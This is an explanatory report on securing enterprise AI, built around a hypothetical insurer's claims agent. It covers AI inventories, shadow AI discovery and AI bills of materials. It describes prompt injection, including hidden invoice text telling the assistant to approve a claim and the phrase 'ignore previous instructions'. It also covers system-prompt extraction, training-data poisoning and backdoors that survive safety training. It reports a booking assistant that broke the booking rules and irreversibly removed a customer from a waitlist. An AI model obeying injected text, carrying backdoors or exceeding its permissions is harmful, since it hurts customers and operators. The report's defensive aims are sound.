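# Security governance of AI systems in companies: inventories, cyber risk management and real-time monitoring

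## What does a company have to protect when it uses AI?

Security governance of AI is how a company decides which AI systems to allow, what they may access, and who is responsible for them when something goes wrong. It is a branch of information security, and the people who already look after the company's passwords, laptops and servers tend to handle it.

A company's AI can include chat tools that staff open in a browser, AI features that vendors add to software the company already pays for, and models that engineers run on the company's own machines. Some of these systems are agents, which produce text and also take actions through tools, such as reading email or changing a database. An agent is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, but an attacker might target other things besides the model. An AI asset is any model, agent, dataset, prompt, key, connection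 or AI service that a company must protect to use AI safely. For example, a database password becomes an AI asset once an agent uses it to sign in.

### An insurer with four kinds of AI

A hypothetical insurer with 2,000 staff uses AI in four ways. Its most ambitious system is a claims assistant built on a hosted model rented from a supplier. The assistant searches company documents, reads incoming email and can write to the claims database. The customer-service department uses a bought product with an AI feature. Developers run coding agents on their laptops. Staff across the company use public chatbots to tidy up letters or summarise reports, some of them without permission.

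Shadow AI is AI that people use for work without the company's approval or knowledge. At the insurer this mostly means chatbots, but a coding agent that a developer installs without asking also counts.

The claims assistant has the most parts, and an attacker can target any of them. Suppose a policyholder emails a repair invoice for a dented car. The assistant's software assembles a prompt, the block of text sent to the model. The prompt contains the insurer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the text of the email and its attachment, and passages found by searching the document store. The model returns text. If that text has the form of a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool, for example to look up the policy or write a note in the claims database. The software then adds the result to the prompt and repeats the process until the task is finished.

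| Part | At the insurer | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier's language model | Exploit bad behaviour that someone trained into it |
| Prompts | Standing instructions, emails, retrieved passages | Slip in new instructions, or extract the insurer's own |
| Document store | Policies, medical reports, past claims | Draw out private records, or plant a document for the model to read later |
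| Keys | Credentials for the model service, mailbox and database | Sign in as the assistant |
| Tools | Mailbox reader, document search, database writer | Trigger actions the insurer never wanted |
| Supplier | The firm that runs the model, and makers of add-on components | Break in there and reach the insurer through it |

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, so that the system follows them. The repair invoice might contain white text on a white background, stating that the claim has passed review and that the assistant should record it as approved. A claims handler would not see this text, but the software would copy it into the prompt next to the insurer's own instructions, and the model may act on both.

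David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the weakness to the way language models work. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never treats the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent safeguard, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a single run of text, and nothing inside it marks some tokens as instructions and others as data. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. Filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" help little, because an attacker can reword the attack endlessly.

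The US standards institute, NIST (2025), does compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. There is no real dispute about the mechanism, but David C worries that engineers infer from the comparison that a cure exists and they need only apply it. This matters for the insurer because it cannot eliminate the risk by buying a product.

NIST distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker is the person using the system, from indirect injection, where a third party plants text in something the system will read and the user is often the victim. The claims assistant is vulnerable to indirect injection because anyone with the claims department's email address can send it text. David C cites a design rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that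 person's level. The insurer would not let a stranger write to the claims database, so the assistant should not be able to write to it while reading a stranger's email. The insurer's design breaks this rule by allowing it to.

It is harder to establish how often such attacks succeed. In August, OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes rankings of software security risks, released a new top ten for language model applications. Practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year running, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the list on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clear-cut cases reach public databases. That may well be true, but the count alone cannot confirm it, because it would also be low if attackers had easier ways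 in. The high ranking rests on expert judgement about what injection could do, and the insurer's reason to take it seriously comes more from the design of the claims assistant than from the number of recorded incidents.

### Leaks and poisoned data

Data leakage ranks second on the OWASP list, and for this risk the practitioners' ranking closely matches the incident record. In the simplest case, no attacker is involved. An employee pastes a claimant's medical report into a public chatbot, and the report is now on another company's servers.

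The claims assistant can also leak information less directly. NIST notes that when a system is supposed to give only a general summary of a database row or a PDF, a user can sometimes get the full text just by asking for it. The system prompt, which contains the assistant's standing instructions, can leak too. In one set of experiments that NIST reports, a handful of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. The insurer should keep passwords out of its system prompt and write it assuming that outsiders will read it. Injection can also cause leaks, since instructions hidden in an email can direct the system to reveal information from someone else's session.

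Data poisoning happens while a model is being trained. The attacker plants corrupt or malicious material in the training data, often to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered only by a particular word or phrase. Developers gather much of their training text from the web, and some published datasets are just lists of web addresses. NIST describes how an attacker can buy some of the domains on such a list and replace the pages.

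In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether poisoning gets harder as training sets grow and the poison becomes a smaller share of the data. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents an attacker needed stayed nearly constant, although the largest dataset was more than forty times the size of the smallest.

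Some months earlier, NIST called poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. The cases it documents are systems that kept learning from whatever input they received, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which lasted less than 24 hours on Twitter in 2016. The two positions are broadly compatible, since an attacker still has to get material into the training set, but a bigger set does not make poisoning much harder.

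The insurer cannot inspect the data its supplier used to train the model. Its own exposure would rise if it fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on past claims, because claimants wrote part of that material and Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. In model poisoning, an attacker tampers with the model itself and offers it to others. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning and extra safety training. The insurer avoids downloading a model from a stranger by renting one, but a developer who tries out a free model on a laptop would reintroduce that risk.

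A file planted in the document store differs from both kinds of poisoning because it leaves the model unchanged. It does its damage when a search brings it into the prompt, so if it carries instructions, it is a form of prompt injection.

### Stolen keys and excessive permissions

A machine identity is an account, key or token that lets software, including an agent, sign in to other systems. The claims assistant needs one for the model service, one for the mailbox and one for the database. Six cyber agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK cover the theft of these credentials in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They are easy to steal when an organisation never changes them, shares them among several agents or stores them carelessly. The theft is also hard to notice, because anyone using the assistant's database key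 appears in the logs as the assistant.

The thief's next steps depend on what the assistant was allowed to do. The agencies give the example of an agent that handles purchasing. For convenience, its owners give it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and they check those permissions only at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Security engineers call this kind of agent a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

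At the insurer, the claims assistant might only need to add notes to the claim in hand. But its hastily set up database account can change any field in any claim, including the bank account for the payout. This gives an attacker a reason to write the hidden line in the invoice. David C puts the worst case of an injection at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. By that measure, the damage at the insurer depends mostly on how someone set up the database account.

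OWASP calls the wider problem excessive agency, meaning too many functions or permissions, or too much freedom to act alone. It rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's ranking this year. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists supply chain risks next, followed by data and model poisoning.

The supply chain matters most for coding agents. Attackers publish malicious tools under names close to those of legitimate ones, and some agents load new software packages as they work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that agents choose tools partly by their written descriptions and more often pick those with persuasive ones.

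### What is new, and what is not

Like ordinary software, AI systems can have bugs, weak passwords and careless suppliers. One difference is that in a system built on a language model, any text that reaches the model can act as a command.

Another is that nobody can fully predict what the system will do. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), NIST's draft guide to applying its general security framework to AI, describes AI behaviour as more dependent on context, more opaque and harder to predict than that of other computer systems. The same prompt can lead an agent to different actions on different days. If the claims assistant passes a test in March, that is therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave in April than the same result would be for a payroll program.

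An AI system can also cause harm without an attacker. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not undo the removal.

A company also has to protect the authority it delegates to AI agents. An agent acts on someone's behalf, with permissions lent by that person or the company, and it may pass those permissions on to other agents. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that ordinary access control judges one request at a time, such as whether an account may read a particular file. A coding agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and also to send data to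 an outside service. Access control would approve both requests, even though together they leak the file's contents. Tallam works for a company that sells AI software and is proposing a new control system, and so has an interest in claiming that existing tools fall short, but the example holds whether or not the proposed system is a good solution.

Much of what a company has to protect stays the same when it uses AI. The six agencies call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and advise companies to secure them within their existing security frameworks. These systems run on servers, connect to networks and sign in with accounts. The insurer's customer-service product, for example, holds a token that opens the customer records, and a thief with that token can copy the records without using the AI feature. A thief can also copy files from a cloud storage folder that someone left public without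 using the AI feature. IBM has found that such surrounding systems were the most common cause of AI breaches. A security team that focused on prompt injection and neglected accounts, cloud settings and connected applications would have its priorities wrong.

The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The claims assistant handles medical and bank details and can change what people receive, so using it goes well beyond that advice. An insurer that still chooses to use it can rely on three practices.

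### Three practices

An AI inventory is a list that a company maintains of its AI assets, with an owner and a use for each. For example, if an access key for an insurer's mailbox leaks, someone at the insurer has to know that the key exists and which system will stop working when they cancel it.

The cyber risk process is the repeated cycle in which a company identifies, rates, treats, accepts and reviews risks to its systems and data. The company uses it to work out which risks matter most. The insurer cannot fix everything this quarter, so somebody has to decide whether to deal with the assistant's database account before the chatbots.

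Real-time monitoring uses records of prompts, outputs, tool calls and sign-ins to show what AI systems are doing as they run. David C recommends paying particular attention to failed tool calls, because an attacker usually needs several tries to get an injection right.

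## How does a company find the AI it is running?

The insurer knows about its claims assistant because its own engineers set it up. It is less likely to know about every coding agent on its developers' laptops or every chatbot its staff open. No single record covers all of them, so a security team has to look for several kinds of trace, such as invoices, network connections and files on laptops.

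| Method | Claims assistant | Bought product with an AI feature | Coding agents | Public chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff declarations and purchase records | Yes | Yes, unless the vendor added the feature later | If developers declare them | Rarely |
| Network and web-proxy logs | Only after someone adds it by hand | The product, but not the feature | The AI service, but not the program using it | Yes |
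| Sign-in logs and app permissions | Its machine identities | Yes | With work accounts only | With work accounts only |
| Software on laptops and in browsers | No | No | Yes, apart from home-made ones | Desktop apps and browser extensions |
| Scans of code and cloud accounts | Yes | No | Settings files stored with the code | No |
| Vendors' agent registries | If built on that vendor's platform | If it runs on that vendor's platform | Well-known products | Some desktop apps |

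### Staff declarations and purchase records

The simplest method is for the security team to send every department a form about the AI it uses, then check the answers against contracts, invoices and expense claims. Departments can also use the form to explain what a system is for, which is hard to work out from a log.

At the insurer, this finds the claims assistant and the customer-service product. It is poor at finding chatbots, because free tools leave no invoice and people who use them without permission have a reason not to say so. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 global survey in which 61% of employees had avoided revealing their use of AI.

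US federal agencies have had to list their AI uses since an executive order of December 2020, which Congress backed with a law two years later. The current rules require each agency to update and publish its list at least once a year, and encourage agencies to keep the public version current between updates. The lists must include pilots and any uses the agency retired in the past year.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has checked these lists several times. GAO's *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023) found incomplete or inaccurate entries in the fiscal 2022 lists of 15 of the 20 agencies that reported any AI. Some entries lacked required details, such as a project's stage, and two agencies had listed items they later decided were not AI. GAO compared the entries with the instructions for writing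 them, so this result does not show how many systems the agencies left out.

The lists have grown quickly since then. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 571 reported uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. The government-wide total for 2025 was about 3,600, up 70% in a year, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. Some of this growth may come from better counting. Changes in definitions also affect the totals. The Department of Energy and NASA reported fewer uses in 2024 than in 2023, which their officials attributed to a clearer definition of research and development.

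GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, an audit from May 2026, found that the Small Business Administration had overlooked a machine learning tool it was using to prevent fraud in pandemic loans. The agency believed it had nothing to report for 2021 to 2023. Officials said they had not asked about AI outside the chief information officer's office. The agency drew up an internal list of 21 uses in 2024 but did not publish it. When the auditors asked why, the staff responsible had left and nobody had documented the decisions. The agency published its first inventory, listing seven uses, on 12 March 2026.

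The insurer would make the same mistake if it sent its form only to the IT department.

### Network and web-proxy logs

Discovery software finds AI services by comparing a company's web proxy logs with a catalogue of known services. A web proxy is a server that passes traffic between the company's computers and the internet, and records where each connection goes. Microsoft catalogues more than 31,000 cloud apps and classes over 1,000 of them as generative AI. This is probably the best method for finding public chatbots, because it works whether or not staff admit to using them, and it covers free tools and personal accounts.

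By default, Microsoft's software can discover only the apps in the catalogue, all of which are public. Customers can add their own apps, so the insurer could enter the claims assistant by hand, but it would have to know about the assistant first.

Bought software causes a different problem because a log may record that staff use the customer-service product but not whether they use its AI feature. This gap is large, since about 95% of users now use applications with built-in AI features, according to Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations*.

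Canale and Soulis describe several more gaps for agents. A proxy log shows a connection to a model supplier but not the program that made it, so an approved coding agent looks the same as a developer's private script. A laptop at home may bypass the company's network unless it runs its own proxy software. If the model runs on the laptop, there is no outside connection to log. Newer encryption can hide the name of the site a program is contacting.

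### Sign-in logs and app permissions

A company's identity system records when people sign in to an outside service with a work account and when they give an outside app permission to use company data. For example, if a claims handler lets an AI note-taking app read their calendar, the record lists the app and the data it can access, while a proxy log would show only the connection.

At the insurer, these records cover the customer-service product, any chatbot that staff open with a work account, and the machine identities that the claims assistant uses. They do not cover personal accounts. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that 67% of people using AI services on company devices did so through non-corporate accounts, according to National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026). A developer who buys a model key with a personal credit card also leaves no record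 of it in the company's sign-in logs.

### Software on laptops and in browsers

Most large companies use management software that lists the programs on each laptop. At the insurer, this list would include commercial coding agents and the desktop versions of chatbots. Browser extensions need a separate check, because they can read the pages a person has open. Security Point Break (2026) reports that at the average company in Verizon's data, more than 15% of users had unauthorised AI extensions.

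A home-made agent is much harder to find than a commercial one. Canale and Soulis compared two agents on the same Windows computer. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, left six kinds of evidence, including installation records, settings folders and a history of recent use. A short Python script that imitated an agent left only two: a connection to a model supplier and a shell (a program that runs text commands) it had opened.

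A security team could instead look for suspicious behaviour by flagging any program that stays connected to the internet while running commands, but ordinary developer tools do this all day. Canale and Soulis point out that any agent can have a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. A rule that ignores which service the program connects to has to flag both or neither.

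Their own tool, Agent Detector, checks the behaviour and compares the connection with a list of known AI services. They tested it on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless programs, three of which were twins.

| Detection method | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless programs flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour alone | 9 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

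Canale and Soulis warn that these results overstate their tool's performance, because they had corrected it after seeing some of the same tests and they scanned each agent within seconds of its start. The tool did worse in longer trials. When an agent connected only occasionally, scans at random times detected it in 15 of 40 attempts.

Many AI services also share internet addresses with unrelated sites. Agent Detector can recognise these services only while the laptop has a record of looking up their names. That record lasts between one and five minutes, so an hourly scan will usually miss an agent that opens one connection and keeps it open for hours. The tool also missed a script that ran for five seconds and an agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on the laptop.

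Laptop scans are a form of staff monitoring, even when they ignore what people type. An hourly record of which agents a person runs becomes a timeline of their work. Canale and Soulis advise employers covered by EU data protection law to assume they need a formal impact assessment before they start scanning.

### Scans of code and cloud accounts

To find AI that engineers have built into the company's systems, the security team can search the company's code for AI software libraries, model names and access keys, and query each cloud account for the models running there. This works well for finding the claims assistant and any experiments around it. Searching the code can also reveal the tools that coding agents use, because developers often store an agent's settings in the same folder as a project's code.

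*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes a scan of one financial services company's account with Amazon's model-hosting service, which found four active models. One of them, a custom classifier in production, was missing from the company's AI register and had no owner. The example is useful, but the researchers were testing their own product on a single workspace, and they do not report how many systems the scan missed.

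The same product reads telemetry, the records a system produces while it runs, and adds any unfamiliar AI system to the register. This works only if engineers have connected the system to a monitoring service, which someone building an unapproved tool may well not have done.

Cloud scans can also cover the connections between agents and their tools. Many agents connect through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. Microsoft sells a scanner that finds these servers on its own cloud and on Amazon's and Google's. Cloud scans cannot search accounts that the company does not know about, and they will not find staff using chatbots in a browser.

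### Agent registries run by vendors

A vendor of an agent-building platform can keep a registry of the agents its customers build there. If the insurer had built the claims assistant on such a platform, the assistant would appear in the vendor's registry without anyone having to declare it. The registry would not include an assistant built elsewhere.

Some vendors also look for agents beyond their own platforms. Canale and Soulis describe how Microsoft's security software finds agents running on company laptops and counts each combination of user, device and type of agent separately. Microsoft's administration website shows the unapproved ones as shadow AI. The software looks for named products, including ChatGPT's desktop app and Claude Desktop, and works only on laptops enrolled in Microsoft's management and security services. It would help the insurer find popular coding agents but not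 a developer's own script.

### How much shadow AI is there?

The most useful measurements come from logs, because people under-report their AI use in surveys. Netskope, a company that sells tools for inspecting web traffic, analysed its customers' data from October 2024 to October 2025. The share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share with company-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%, with some people using both.

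The share of AI users on personal accounts fell, but the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled over the same period. Suppose a company began with 100 AI users, 78 of them on personal accounts. If it followed both trends, it would end with 300 users, and the number on personal accounts would nearly double to 141, or 47% of the total.

Netskope also found that the average organisation used eight AI apps, up from six. In the top 1% of organisations, the figure rose from 47 to 89. These companies had all bought a product that helps control AI use, so companies without one may well use more AI apps.

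Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says that employee use of "shadow AI" tripled to 45%. The underlying report, as National Law Review quotes it, counts regular AI users "authorized or not". The 45% therefore includes all regular AI use on company devices, and shadow AI use must be lower.

If the insurer matched Verizon's average, 900 of its 2,000 staff would use AI regularly. About 420 to 600 of them would have personal accounts, based on Netskope's figure of 47% and Verizon's of 67%. It is hard to choose between the figures because the two companies studied different customers. Personal accounts are also only a rough proxy for shadow AI, since some employers allow them and people can use a work account for a tool that nobody approved.

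There is much less evidence about unapproved agents. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people from 27 organisations that run critical infrastructure. All but one reported shadow AI, and the exception had blocked unapproved tools early on. None reported shadow agents. Canale and Soulis, however, cite a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments. The study found that half the developers had at least one MCP server, and that some of these servers were missing from the central inventory.

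The interviewees could report only what somebody had noticed, and agents are harder to notice than chatbots, so I don't think their answers are good evidence that the agents were absent. Infrastructure operators may still have fewer agents than software companies do.

### Merging the lists

The insurer now has six overlapping lists. The claims assistant might be "Claims Helper" on a staff form and "claims-prod-2" in the cloud account, but it is one AI asset and belongs in one entry. Names are a poor guide to duplicates, so where it can, the team should match on something more stable, such as an account number, a web address or the identifier the sign-in system gives each app. The key the assistant uses to open the database is a separate asset and needs its own entry, linked to the assistant's.

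On a small scale, Agent Detector combines all the evidence about one tool and one user into a single finding, then marks how recently the tool was used and how reliable the evidence is. It treats a known installation folder as strong evidence and a connection to a shared internet address as weak evidence.

Mistakes still get through. An earlier version reported a GitHub Copilot command-line agent that was not on the computer, because a different Copilot product had started using the same settings folder. A person should check weak matches before they enter the inventory.

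Each entry also needs an owner. In Bandara and colleagues' system, a newly discovered model enters the register as "pending review", and an administrator gets a task to review and register it. A chatbot that forty people use without permission may have no obvious owner, so the insurer could name the head of the department that uses it most. The inventory itself also needs an owner, or it may lapse when staff leave, as it did at the Small Business Administration.

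The team then has to keep the list current. It can check logs and scan laptops every hour or every day, but staff will not fill in a form that often. A sensible approach is to repeat the full search on a fixed schedule and recheck an entry whenever something relevant changes, such as when a contract is renewed, an app gets a new permission, a new model appears in a cloud account or the entry's owner leaves.

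Agents may make lists go out of date faster, because they can write scripts and set up tools that nobody has approved. Canale and Soulis model this as a race. Each month a company retires a share *δ* of its unapproved tools. A fraction *φ* of the tools are themselves agents or call a model, and each of these creates *σ* new tools a month. The total grows exponentially when

*σφ* > *δ*

For example, if one tool in ten can create others and each of those makes one new tool a month, the company must retire more than 10% of all its tools every month to prevent runaway growth. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of *σ*, so companies can use the model to decide what to watch for, but it is not evidence that any company has reached runaway growth.

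### Estimating what is still missing

Suppose the insurer finds 120 AI assets in its proxy logs and 90 in its cloud and sign-in records, with 60 appearing in both. It has found 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different assets. The overlap can also help it estimate how many it has missed.

Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks. Here, the assets in the proxy logs are the marked fish. Of the 90 assets in the cloud and sign-in records, 60 also appear in the proxy logs, which is two-thirds. If the proxy logs contain two-thirds of all the insurer's AI assets, and they contain 120, then the total is 180:

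120 × 90 / 60 = 180

The insurer has found 150, so about 30 are missing.

The calculation assumes that an asset in one source is no more likely than any other asset to be in the other source. In practice, a popular product used with a work account tends to show up in both, while an obscure tool may show up in neither. Imagine that the insurer really has 300 AI assets, of which 100 are easy to find and 200 are hard to find:

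| | Real number | In proxy logs | In cloud and sign-in records | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 100 | 80 | 70 | 56 |
| Hard to find | 200 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 300 | 120 | 90 | 60 |

The totals in the three right-hand columns match what the insurer observed, so it would still estimate 180 assets. But 150 would be missing instead of 30. The easy assets dominate both lists and inflate the overlap, so the proxy logs appear to cover two-thirds of the company's AI when they cover 40%.

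The estimate can also be too high if many assets appear in only one source, because the overlap is then small. For example, a chatbot used with a personal account appears only in the proxy logs, and a database key appears only in the cloud records. Poor matching also raises the estimate. If the team failed to recognise 10 of the 60 duplicates, it would count 160 assets and estimate a total of 216.

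The insurer could check the estimate of 180 against a third source by scanning a random sample of laptops and counting how many of the AI assets found there are already on the merged list. If the scan found 40 assets and only 20 were on the list, the list would cover about half of the AI assets on the laptops, and the estimate would look much too low. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor of discovery tools that puts typical coverage at roughly a third, based on a study of its own customers. The vendor has an interest in a low number, and the insurer would learn more from its own sample.

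## What should the record of each AI asset contain?

Once the insurer has merged its lists, every AI asset has one entry, but that entry may be little more than a name. The security team needs two kinds of record to make it useful. An inventory entry states who owns the system, what it is for, which data it reaches and what it may do. A bill of materials lists what went into the system, such as models, datasets and software libraries.

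The team uses an asset's inventory entry and its bill of materials at different moments. If the claims assistant starts approving odd payments at night, the team looks in the assistant's inventory entry for the name of the person who can switch it off. If researchers announce a flaw in a program that reads PDFs, the team searches the bills of materials for that program.

### The inventory entry

| Field | Claims assistant |
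|---|---|
| Names | "Claims Helper" on the staff form, "claims-prod-2" in the cloud account |
| Type | Agent that the insurer built on a rented model |
| Business owner | Head of claims |
| Technical owner | Lead engineer, claims systems |
| Purpose | Read incoming claims, look up policies, write notes for claims handlers |
| Data it reaches | Policies, medical reports, bank details, past claims, incoming email |
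| Actions it may take | Read the mailbox, search documents, write to the claims database |
| Who can send it text | Anyone with the claims department's email address |
| Human check | None before it writes to the database |
| Next review | February 2027, or sooner if its model, permissions, supplier contract or owner changes |

The line about who can send text to the system would be of little use in an ordinary software inventory, but the insurer includes it because of indirect prompt injection.

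The assistant's three machine identities have their own linked entries.

| Machine identity | What it can do | What the assistant needs | Last replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service key | Send prompts to the supplier's model | The same | September 2026 |
| Mailbox token | Read the claims mailbox | The same | September 2026 |
| Database account | Change any field in any claim, including the bank account for the payout | Add notes to the claim in hand | Never |

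The team should record where the company stores each key but never the key itself, since anyone who read it in the inventory could sign in as the assistant. To fill in the third column, an engineer has to work out what the job requires. This takes some effort, but without it the team could not tell from a list of current permissions that the database account has far more power than it needs.

### The bill of materials

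Software companies were making bills of materials before the current wave of AI. CISA, the US cyber agency, wrote *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) with 17 partner organisations and released it in July. It updates a 2021 baseline and applies to all software. Nine of its 17 data fields describe the list itself, including its author and date. The other eight describe each component, including its name, version, producer, licence and hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file, and it changes if someone alters the file.

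A general list would cover the claims assistant's software libraries but not the data behind its model. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the G7 countries' cyber agencies, published *Software Bill of Materials for AI: Minimum Elements*. It groups 50 fields into seven clusters, and some of the fields come from the general list. The agencies say that companies should use it in addition to the general list, because AI systems are also software.

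The guidance is voluntary, but companies may still encounter it in contracts. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), tells companies that sell or deploy AI to expect more customers to ask for such lists.

The table shows how the insurer might fill in some fields from each cluster. The model and the software library have invented names.

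| G7 cluster | Field | Claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Author | The insurer's claims systems team |
| | Timestamp | 3 November 2026, 10:15 |
| System level properties | System components | Model, document store, mailbox reader, document search, database writer, claimpdf 4.2.1 |
| | System data flow | Email to prompt, prompt to supplier's model, model output to tools, tools to claims database |
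| Models | Model name | Example Large |
| | Model version | Unknown |
| | Model hash value | Unknown |
| Dataset properties | Dataset provenance | Training data: unknown. Test data: 200 of the insurer's past claims |
| | Dataset sensitivity | Test data includes medical and bank details |
| Infrastructure | Infrastructure software | Python, the cloud provider's runtime environment |
| Security properties | Security controls | Encrypted connections, staff sign-in, filter on incoming email |
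| Key performance indicators | Security metrics | Ignored 46 of 50 hidden instructions in an October test |
| | Operational performance | Available 99.7% of the time last quarter |

A field in the record can be marked "unknown". The G7 agencies tell authors to do this when a producer gives no version or when the author has no access to the model file, and both apply to the insurer. CISA also asks authors to distinguish what they do not know from what they are withholding. If the model supplier wrote its own list and kept its training data secret, it should mark that field as withheld. The insurer could then ask about it, whereas a blank might mean that nobody had looked.

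The G7 fields leave out important facts about an agent. The working group considered a field for how much a system decides by itself, and recognised that it would help people judge the damage from a compromise. It left the field out, partly because jurisdictions may handle autonomy differently, such as through safety rules. The fields also don't list each account a system uses and what that account may do, although an author can describe access controls in general terms. A company that relied on the bill of materials alone would therefore have no record of the assistant's database account, which has more access than it needs.

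The system prompt has no field of its own either. The insurer could list it as a component with a version number, since changing its wording can alter the assistant's behaviour as much as changing the software.

### Machine-readable formats

A person could type the table above into a spreadsheet, but a company with hundreds of systems needs lists that software can search. CISA names two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, and advises companies to accept either. According to *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026), version 3.0 of SPDX added profiles for AI models and datasets, and CycloneDX has a machine learning version that can record training settings, the origin of data and ethical considerations.

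In CycloneDX, the assistant's PDF library would look like this:

```
{
  "type": "library",
  "name": "claimpdf",
  "version": "4.2.1",
  "purl": "pkg:pypi/claimpdf@4.2.1"
}
```

The last line is a package URL, a standard identifier that combines the library's public registry (here PyPI, the main one for Python), name and version. Two teams might call the same library "ClaimPDF" and "pdf reader" in their notes, but the package URL would be the same.

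### Looking up a flaw

Suppose researchers announce that a specially made PDF can take over any computer running a version of the claimpdf library older than 4.2.3. The security team searches all its bills of materials for the library's package URL and finds two systems. The claims assistant uses version 4.2.1, which is vulnerable, and an engineer's experiment with summarising policies uses version 4.3.0, which isn't.

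The search finds nothing for the customer-service product because its vendor never supplied a bill of materials. The product may still contain claimpdf, so somebody has to ask the vendor. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require a bill of materials for software products sold in the EU. It will be part of the product's technical documentation, which vendors don't have to share with customers, so the insurer should still ask for a copy in its contract.

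The team then checks the assistant's inventory entry, which shows that anyone can email the assistant a PDF and that its database account can redirect payouts. The team therefore gives this flaw top priority. The technical owner stops the assistant from opening attachments, installs version 4.2.3 and generates a new bill of materials, since each new version of a system should have its own.

Most matches are less serious. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) studied 2,414 open-source projects and checked a sample of the resulting warnings by hand. Although the lists of components were accurate, 92.0% of the sampled warnings were false alarms, mainly because the projects never ran the vulnerable part of the library they contained.

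Zhou and colleagues could remove 61.9% of the false alarms by tracing which functions each program calls. Out of 100 warnings, 92 would be false and 8 real. If the tracing removed no real ones, about 43 warnings would remain, including the 8 real ones. The team would have much less work, but most of the warnings it checked would still be false.

A vendor can also use a format called VEX to publish an advisory stating that a flaw does not affect its product. Zhou and colleagues point out that VEX only conveys the vendor's conclusion, and the vendor still has to do the analysis.

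### How accurate are automatically generated lists?

CISA wants component lists to be complete enough that a company can rule out a flaw if the affected component is not listed. It also says that tools have improved enough since 2021 for recipients to expect accurate data. Tests published in the same year as CISA's statement give reasons to doubt this.

*Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of four popular tools with the actual contents of 200 projects in each of three programming languages. The table gives the results for the tool that found components best in each language.

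| Language | Best tool | Listed components that were correct | True components that were listed | Versions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Microsoft | 44.4% | 66.4% | 69.8% |
| Java | Microsoft | 79.3% | 98.4% | 95.6% |
| JavaScript | GitHub | 88.2% | 86.7% | 90.4% |

The Python results matter most because developers write so much AI software in Python. If the version figure applies to the components the tool found, a given library would appear with its correct version about 46% of the time (0.664 × 0.698). The insurer's search for claimpdf could easily have missed the library or returned the wrong version.

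Much of the problem starts with developers, who often leave version numbers out of the file that names the libraries a Python project needs. Bhuiyan and colleagues traced 62% of the missing Python versions in GitHub's lists to this habit. The remedy is a lock file, which a package manager creates to record the exact version of every library it installs, including libraries that other libraries need. Zhou and colleagues found that tools produce accurate and consistent lists when they work from lock files.

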